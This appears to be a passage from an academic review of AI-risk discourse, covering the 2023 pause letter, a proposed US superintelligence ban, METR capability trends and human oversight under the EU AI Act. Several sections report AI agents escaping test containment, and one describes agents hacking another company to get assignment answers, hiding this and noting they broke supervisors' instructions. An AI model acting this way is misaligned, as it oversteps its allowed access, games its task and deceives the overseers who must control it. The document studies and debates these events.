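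Some of this other writing discusses chips and rivalry in detail. MIRI's proposed "off switch" would depend on governments tracking AI hardware. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China in which each side's computing power affects how fast it can advance. Jedlička, who criticises other scenarios for ignoring politics, thinks this one may be closer to reality.

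"AI 2027" does not treat the outcome as fixed either. It has two endings, which depend on whether the leading American company decides to slow down. Competition puts the United States and China under heavy pressure, as Dafoe's theory would predict, but a small group's decision still changes the outcome.

"AI 2027" appeared just over six months after the reviewers' search, and their choice of databases would have excluded it anyway, along with the forums and the laboratories' own reports. The finding that authors neglect chips, money and politics is therefore reasonably good evidence about journal papers up to September 2024, but poor evidence about "the X-risk community", a phrase the reviewers use several times.

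### Is progress slowing down?

Bareis and colleagues rely on Thorstad for their doubts about the growth of machine intelligence. He argues that the evidence is against the *singularity hypothesis*, the prediction that machine intelligence will grow rapidly until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. His reasons are that computer hardware is improving more slowly than it used to and that each new advance takes more research effort.

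Evidence from November 2026 counts against the idea that AI progress is already slowing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

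The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tenfold increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent gains on long tasks are therefore more impressive than the early gains on short ones.

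The results also give some support to the reviewers' warning about benchmarks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers does not mean that a model can do any 27-hour job.

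Newsroom America also describes METR's finding, earlier in November, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This challenges Thorstad's point about research effort more directly, because if AI does more of the research, progress can accelerate even though each advance requires more work.

None of this shows that growth will continue until machines exceed people as much as people exceed mice. The trend has depended on companies buying ever more chips, and a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could interrupt it. A forecaster who extends METR's line for another five years has to assume that neither will happen, and Bareis and colleagues want forecasters to state such assumptions.

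### Losing control without consciousness

The reviewers are right that many authors invoke machine consciousness without explaining it, but people can lose control of a system that is not conscious. In November 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines, and he could not stop it.

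Even within the sample, some authors define dangerous AI by what it can do. Dung lists planning, persuasion, hacking and science among the areas in which a system would presumably have to surpass people, and none of these requires it to feel anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) similarly set out to assess the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI across the industry, partly by measuring the abilities that could lead to that loss.

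Real incidents have since occurred on a small scale. In summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. The European Union was expected to investigate the two companies, according to *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ). 黃 (2026) adds in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that officials had not found that either company had broken the law.

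These incidents show that an AI system can go where its developers did not intend, so "wishful worries" is a poor description of the whole subject. They were still very far from a takeover, and they do not show that one is likely. They also support Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to look at the people involved. Employees designed the tests and decided how securely to contain the agents, and European officials have asked the companies how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

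## From the 2023 pause letter to proposals for a ban

The escape of AI agents in 2026 strengthened a campaign that had begun three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories feared that people were losing control of AI systems and demanded control over AI's development. By September 2026 a bill based on the same fear had reached the US Congress with a much stronger demand, a ban on superintelligence.

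### A request for six months

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on less powerful AI could continue.

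One sentence of the letter covers control over both AI development and AI systems. It describes laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The signatories reasoned that people should control the race because they could not control the minds. They also thought this was possible, and wrote "We can do so here" after noting that society had "hit pause" on human cloning and other dangerous technologies.

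More than 31,000 people have signed the 2023 pause letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Dafoe's theory would predict the lack of a pause, because the signatories could not assure any company that its rivals would stop too.

In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", Goudarzi (2023) reported. Altman and Hassabis both signed. The statement repeated the letter's warning without demanding a pause, so the head of an AI company could endorse it without changing anything his company did.

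Politicians soon took up the warning. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September. In California, the organisation behind the May statement helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues say that the story of catastrophic AI is already creating "political lock-in effects". The California bill is a poor example of such effects, since the governor vetoed it in 2024.

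### The reply by the authors of *Stochastic Parrots*

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper argued that such models string words together from patterns in their training text without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the citation. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype".

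The two groups disagreed most about the danger. The signatories worried mainly about future systems that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Gebru and colleagues called such minds imaginary and listed harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic text and images were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. The letter did touch on some of these harms, though Gebru and colleagues said it addressed none of them. Its signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda, and called for liability when AI causes harm.

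They also explain the problem differently. The signatories say laboratories are caught in a race and have built something they cannot control. Gebru and colleagues think this explanation shifts blame from companies to their products. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote, and they called the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Both explanations can be true, because a company may choose to compete for profit and still be unable to stop alone without losing its customers.

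The signatories wanted to limit what companies could train, and wanted governments to track powerful systems and the large amounts of computing power needed to build them. Gebru and colleagues wanted rules for systems of any size. Companies would have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, tell people when they were looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produced. Both lists include marking synthetic media, and a government could adopt both.

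However, limiting training by a system's power requires a way to measure that power. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She also said the letter's account of AI benefited supporters of the institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor.

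### Whether the race is preordained

Gebru and colleagues accused the signatories of asking society to "adapt" to a seemingly predetermined future, and argued that the race is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

This is a good criticism of a six-month pause, which by itself changes only the speed of AI development. It is less fair to the rest of the letter, whose signatories wrote that powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident" that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. Under that condition, powerful AI might never be developed. Their claim that AI "will cause" dramatic economic and political disruption sounds determinist, but they also asked whether people should develop minds that might replace them.

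So both groups hold that people can control how AI is developed. They differ over the systems themselves. The signatories feared that people were losing control of them, while Gebru and colleagues saw them as products that their makers should answer for.

An incident in summer 2026 bears on both positions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company to find the answers to their assignment. The company was Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she signed the reply. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. After this, it is hard to call the loss of control imaginary, whether or not the agents understood anything in the 2021 paper's sense. But OpenAI had set up the exercise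 and took nearly two weeks to notice the breach, the kind of failure for which Gebru and colleagues wanted to hold builders accountable.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

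The new demand is narrower than the old one, because it leaves companies free to train models far more powerful than GPT-4 as long as they fall short of superintelligence. It is also much stronger, because the ban would last until certain conditions were met rather than until a set date. The condition about scientists concerns control over the systems, while the one about the public concerns control over their development. The public could therefore refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or which countries' publics would count.

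American legislators then adopted the campaign's language. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the 2023 letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". This quotation is firmer evidence of influence than Oldenburg and Papyshev could offer for their three manifestos, although Sanders may have used the letter to support something he already wanted.

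### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a broader bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence in the United States.

The definition changed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's initial summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

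Sanders and Casar would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Mitchell asked where the line falls, and this definition sets it at a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

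Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

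The sponsors justify these measures by citing a loss of control over AI systems. Sanders said that the companies' leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control". His office also quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay their work if safety fell behind, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI did pause training later that month after another escape, but the pause was voluntary and the company could decide when to resume, whereas a law would take such decisions away from it.

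### Objections to the bill

The bill's broadest provision bans systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research and hack into computers, another listed trait. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The ban also covers possessing or funding such a system, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

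This is a serious problem with the drafting. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but a general-purpose model that helps find new drugs may well be able to deceive someone too. A stricter definition, perhaps with a measured threshold for each trait, would bring the text closer to what he described.

*Reason* also makes a weaker objection, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. Governments restrict plutonium before anyone builds a bomb with it, and a law that applied only after superintelligence had done harm would be useless if MIRI is right that nobody would get a second try. But people who reject MIRI's argument have good reason to prefer liability after the fact.

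Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom the Future of Life Institute lists among the 2023 letter's prominent signatories, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years, and supported creating an AI agency. But he thought a permanent, unilateral ban was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also complained, much as Gebru and colleagues had in 2023, that the sponsors focused on hypothetical risks and neglected current ones.

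Marcus preferred a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the Future of Life Institute's executive director at the time of the letter. It would let developers build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. Companies would then have a reason to work on safety, whereas a permanent ban would not reward them for making their systems safe. Sanders and Casar could reply that a company eager to proceed will always find evidence that it is ready.

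The American ban would be unilateral at first, because it would bind American companies while diplomats were still negotiating the international ban that the sponsors also want. Sanders compared the task to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan gave up American missiles in exchange for the Soviet Union giving up its own, so the comparison supports an agreement with China better than it supports the United States stopping first.

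Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Others who share the sponsors' fears withheld their support. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. In November, Casar called for a smaller successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once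 and never defines it, so he would have to write that part almost from scratch.

### AI as a driver of history

In May 2026, before the bill existed, Zachary used Sanders as his main example of determinism in American politics. In Technology and Society, he discussed a video lecture from October 2025 in which Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Zachary thought Sanders spoke of AI as a kind of alien force acting on society, with nobody in charge of it. He asked whether Sanders was a victim of "false consciousness", a Marxist term for being unaware of what drives one's thinking.

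Sanders did not think Americans were helpless. In the lecture he called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and for higher taxes on the rich to fund health care for everyone. Zachary argues that such measures adapt society to AI and leave AI itself alone. That was a fair description of the lecture, but it no longer fit Sanders's position, because he had proposed the halt to data centres two months before the essay appeared, and it does not fit the ban at all.

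Sanders still expects AI to transform society. In February he told the Senate that it was the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). This is a strong form of the claim that technology determines social change. But he rejects the separate claim that technology follows its own logic, because he blames AI's development on "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His belief that AI will transform society is his reason for wanting a ban backed by prison sentences, and a ban would be pointless only if he also believed that AI would arrive regardless.

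But the same belief in AI's importance can be a reason to race. The day before the bill came out, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He and Sanders both think superintelligence would decide the future. Sanders expects nobody could control it, while Trump's remark makes sense only if the winner could. They therefore disagree largely about control over systems, which talk of history does not settle.

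A warning about a powerful technology may start a race to build it, as the Einstein letter did. Sanders tries to prevent this by stressing that the systems escape their makers' control. If listeners remember only that the systems are powerful, his speeches could help those who want to build them. Zachary thinks the many warnings about technology since 1945 may have left people numb, in which case Sanders's speeches would have little effect either way.

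### Experts, legislators and the public

STS scholars often object that warnings about AI leave the decisions to experts. Zachary observes that the warnings come mainly from companies, people who build AI and "self-appointed sentries" who specialise in assessing risk. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the 2023 signatories that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide, and added that academics should not either, since many depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI produces.

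The charge fits the 2023 letter well. The letter addressed laboratories first and governments only as a fallback, and it left laboratories and experts to write and audit the safety rules. Society's part was mostly to "adapt". The 2025 statement gives the public a veto by requiring its "buy-in", but that word means agreeing to someone else's plan.

Sanders and Casar appeal to voters much more directly. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", Sanders said when he announced the bill. In June, he had said that workers, parents, teachers, artists and scientists should decide the future of AI, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). That is close to what Gebru and colleagues asked for. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives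 also want presidential candidates to take up the ban. That would put it before the electorate.

Voters may care more about AI's present harms than about superintelligence. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose data centres. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment. Gebru and colleagues emphasised present harms of this kind, and someone who is angry about a data centre near their home does not necessarily have a view about superintelligence.

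The choice between a permanent ban and a conditional one also affects who decides whether superintelligence can be built. Marcus criticizes the bill because only an act of Congress could lift its ban. From a democratic point of view, this is an advantage, because elected representatives would have to vote to allow superintelligence before anyone could build it. Under the rule Marcus prefers, an independent authority could let a company build it without such a vote.

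Even so, experts would have a great deal of power under the bill. Legislators cannot test whether a model greatly accelerates AI research, so officials in the new department would have to judge which systems fall under the ban. They would also write the rules that end the pause. An advisory board of AI experts would help them, with no seats reserved for the workers, parents and artists whom Sanders named in June.

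## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Sanders and Casar want to ban AI that nobody could control. The AI Act that the European Union (EU) passed in 2024 instead lets companies sell most AI systems in Europe, but people must be able to supervise those that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. European legislators in effect promised that AI would spread through hospitals, offices and welfare agencies while people stayed in charge of it.

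The promise of human oversight is also a sociotechnical imaginary, and unlike the futures in company leaders' essays, it has become law. In 2018 the European Commission convened 52 experts, about half of them from industry. Their April 2019 guidelines listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and two years later the Commission included a duty of oversight in its draft law. American officials now make the same promise. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that "keep a human in the loop" is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. The phrase means that a person reviews what an AI system proposes before anyone acts on it.

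The promise concerns control over systems. The Act deals with control over development mainly in a separate article, which bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents as such, so it was never meant to deal with incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test. Developers of these models have separate duties under the Act and can sign a code of practice. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see a structural tension in this combination of a binding law and a voluntary code.

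The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the *provider*, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
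- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

If a company uses AI to screen job applications, for example, its recruiter might need to know that the system undervalues people who have taken time off to raise children. She would also need a way to bring back a candidate it had rejected.

The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, that person must have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. This requirement partly answers *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which criticised the draft for paying little attention to overseers' responsibilities. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

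*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but not to be present, and that a regulator can hardly verify this ability. A hospital can easly show an inspector its override button, but would find it much harder to show that a tired radiologist would press it at the right moment.

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera footage to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if legislators consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore removes the second check where a false match could do serious harm, such as leading to a wrongful arrest.

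None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after those dates, although the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged older system and never have to meet Article 14.

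### Whether law can guide technology

The Commission invited written comments after publishing its draft in April 2021. The political scientist Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses from AI developers, other businesses, campaign groups, academics, public authorities and private citizens. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise three disagreements he found among the respondents: what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene in technical debates.

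The disagreement partly followed the respondents' interests. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* (Lavorgna, 2024) reports that many businesses, along with a few campaign groups and academics, wanted clearer definitions and as little regulation as possible. Other campaign groups and academics stressed AI's potential harms and wanted bolder laws to restrain the worst excesses of technologies they otherwise thought useful.

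Neither position is hard determinism, because companies that ask for a clearer definition and campaigners who ask for a bolder law both expect the law to have an effect. They disagreed more about how much the law *should* direct technology than about whether it can. The 302 responses are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one was, because respondents chose to write in and large companies can pay staff to do so.

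Lavorgna followed a similar argument about police use of AI through the European Parliament's debates of 2023 and 2024. Centre-right members wanted the police to be able to use live facial recognition to find abducted children and stop terrorists. Left-wing and Green opponents called the technology flawed and intrusive, and wanted to ban it. The liberal member Dita Charanzová said that nobody should ban hammers because people sometimes hit their fingers. One of Richter's American interviewees had also compared AI to a hammer.

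These politicians were deciding whether society should have a particular use of AI at all, which no human overseer can settle. For example, an officer who checks every match can correct mistakes but cannot decide whether the city should have the cameras.

### Asilomar and governable emergence

The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut traces the confidence behind laws like the AI Act to a meeting about genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. Research resumed, and in 1976 the US National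 Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines.

In *Remembering the Future*, his chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Hurlbut (2015) calls the imaginary that grew out of Asilomar *governable emergence*. In this imaginary, scientists produce new technologies, experts foresee which are dangerous, and legislators then contain those dangers through law. Legislators always act late because they have to wait for scientists to tell them what is coming. Citizens can ask whether the precautions are strong enough, but by then the experts have already decided what counts as a risk. The organisers at Asilomar set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, two subjects on which the public might have had strong opinions.

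Governable emergence combines determinism about technological development, the belief that new technologies arrive on a schedule society does not set, with confidence that experts and lawyers can make each one safe.

The AI Act follows the same pattern in several ways. Legislators sorted uses of AI into levels of risk, attached precautions to each level, and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. Article 14 also makes people responsible for catching what this process misses, especially risks that "persist" after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore has to notice problems that the system's developers failed to foresee or remove, usually with less technical knowledge than the developers had.

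Hurlbut's criticism is mostly about who gets to define the problem, and it does not show that containment fails. Genetic engineering has caused no known disaster of the kind the biologists at Asilomar feared. The AI Act also depended less on experts than Asilomar did. Elected politicians argued in public about facial recognition, and the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without rewriting the whole law.

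### Control as a property of the whole arrangement

Article 14 describes control as belonging to an individual with the knowledge and power to intervene. The sociologist Laura Sartori and the computer scientist Andreas Theodorou (2022) take a wider view in *A sociotechnical perspective for the future of AI*. They treat AI as a social practice within particular institutions, and describe intelligent machines as "magnifying glasses" that enlarge existing inequalities. On this view, human control depends on how an organisation designs, uses and answers for a system, and on whether the people affected can see how it works and contest what it does. Sartori and Theodorou warn that none of these measures solves every problem.

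A person who reviews an AI system's decisions one at a time can check each one properly and still miss a pattern across them. Suppose a bank's system refuses loans to people in one district twice as often as to similar people elsewhere. Each refusal may look reasonable to the employee who checks it. Only someone who compares thousands of decisions will find the pattern, and correcting it requires authority over the system. Johnson and Verdicchio made a related point when they counted staff and investors as parts of a share-trading system.

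A drawback of the wider view is that, when control belongs to a whole organisation, each person in it can say the failure happened elsewhere. Articles 14 and 26 at least give specific duties to the provider and the deployer.

### Oversight that reassures without controlling

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such duties achieve much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials could depart from a machine's advice, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful".

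Each type has a weakness. An agency can avoid making "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without review. An official with discretion can correct a bad recommendation, but also overrule a good one out of prejudice. Requiring "meaningful" input seems stronger, but an agency cannot comply reliably until somebody defines the term.

Green finds two flaws in all of these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies assign them. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because the public hears that a person is checking them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. The second flaw depends largely on the first, since the reassurance is misleading only if the reviewers cannot do what the public expects.

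When something goes wrong, the reviewer is also the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator in a highly automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed and reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the designers had given the operators a light that could mislead them.

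In a later case, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. Uber had given one safety driver the tedious job of monitoring a car that rarely required intervention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against their complacency.

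Article 26 offers some protection against this. A caseworker blamed for an algorithm's mistake could point out that her employer never gave her the training or authority the law requires, though that would help only if she had kept some proof.

### How well people catch AI errors

Most of the good evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers know the right answers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites one such experiment against Article 14. Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans, with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI.

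That figure looks less bad beside the study's other main result. With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from about 87 percent to about 96 percent. Of the roughly 4 errors they still made per 100 diagnoses, fewer than 2 came from following bad advice. The AI helped them much more often than it misled them. The result is discouraging only if clinicians are expected to catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes, which is roughly the aim of Article 14.

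*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, randomly divided into two groups, worked through six written cases. One group could consult accurate advice from a chatbot, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on average and the second about 73 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because the errors affected only half of the second group's cases, the gap in those cases was probably larger than the average gap.

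All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The trial was small, and a commercial system that was wrong half the time would not stay in use for long. Still, the trial is evidence against relying on awareness, which is all that Article 14 requires on automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes the same criticism from a legal standpoint. Automation bias also depends on how a system presents its advice and the conditions in which people use it, and telling overseers about the bias does not change these factors.

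*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, not limited to medicine, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved results where people were the better judges, but adding people worsened results where AI was better, presumably because people overruled the AI at the wrong times.

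As AI improves at a task, human review becomes harder to defend purely as a way to reduce errors. Reviewers become more likely to do harm when they intervene, the remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, and reviewers get less practice making the decision themselves.

### The case for keeping the duty

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that human oversight can serve besides accuracy. A woman who loses her disability payments may reasonably want someone to hear her case, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. The paper also notes that people trust an AI system more when they know that a human takes part in the decision. This added trust is a benefit when the human has real influence, but if the human merely approves what the machine proposes, it is the false reassurance that Green describes.

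The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the records for at least six months, which produces evidence of how the systems are used. If the records show that an official approved 4,000 recommendations in a row, at a few seconds each, a court will find it difficult to believe that anyone was overseeing the system.

European judges have already ruled that a decision can count as automated even when a person nominally reviews it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that SCHUFA itself was making an automated decision if the banks drew "strongly" on its scores, even if a bank employee formally made the final decision. The ruling applied data protection law, and it somewhat strengthens the most common type of policy in Green's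 survey.

Regulators could also test oversight directly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking whether a deployer complies with Article 14. With a checklist, regulators can confirm that a stop button exists and that the staff attended a course. An empirical test would measure whether staff who monitor the system for a set time notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and correct the decisions accurately. Such tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. But airports have long done something similar, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

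Better arrangements can also improve results. In Sweden, Hernström and colleagues (2025) ran a breast cancer screening trial with more than 105,000 women. They compared the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, with one in which an AI system rated the risk in each scan, and two radiologists read the scans with the highest ratings while one read the rest. The second procedure found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. The trial did not measure how often the radiologists corrected the AI, so it is only indirect evidence about oversight, but it shows the value of deciding in advance where human attention is most useful.

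### A caseworker and a benefits decision

Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI system that looks for people with undeclared income and recommends stopping their housing benefit. The Act classes the system as high-risk. A caseworker receives 60 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, so she has seven and a half minutes for each. Checking one properly, by reading bank statements and calling the tenant, takes half an hour.

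If 5 percent of the 60 daily recommendations are wrong, three tenants a day could lose money they need for rent. The caseworker has time to check 15 cases properly, and only if she approves the other 45 without looking at them. If she picks the 15 at random, she will find an average of 0.75 of the three mistakes (15/60 × 3), so her override button makes very little difference even though it works.

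More time is the most obvious remedy. To check all 60 cases, the agency would need four caseworkers instead of one, which would use up much of the money it hoped to save. It could instead follow the Swedish example and direct full checks to the cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, such as those of families who would face eviction.

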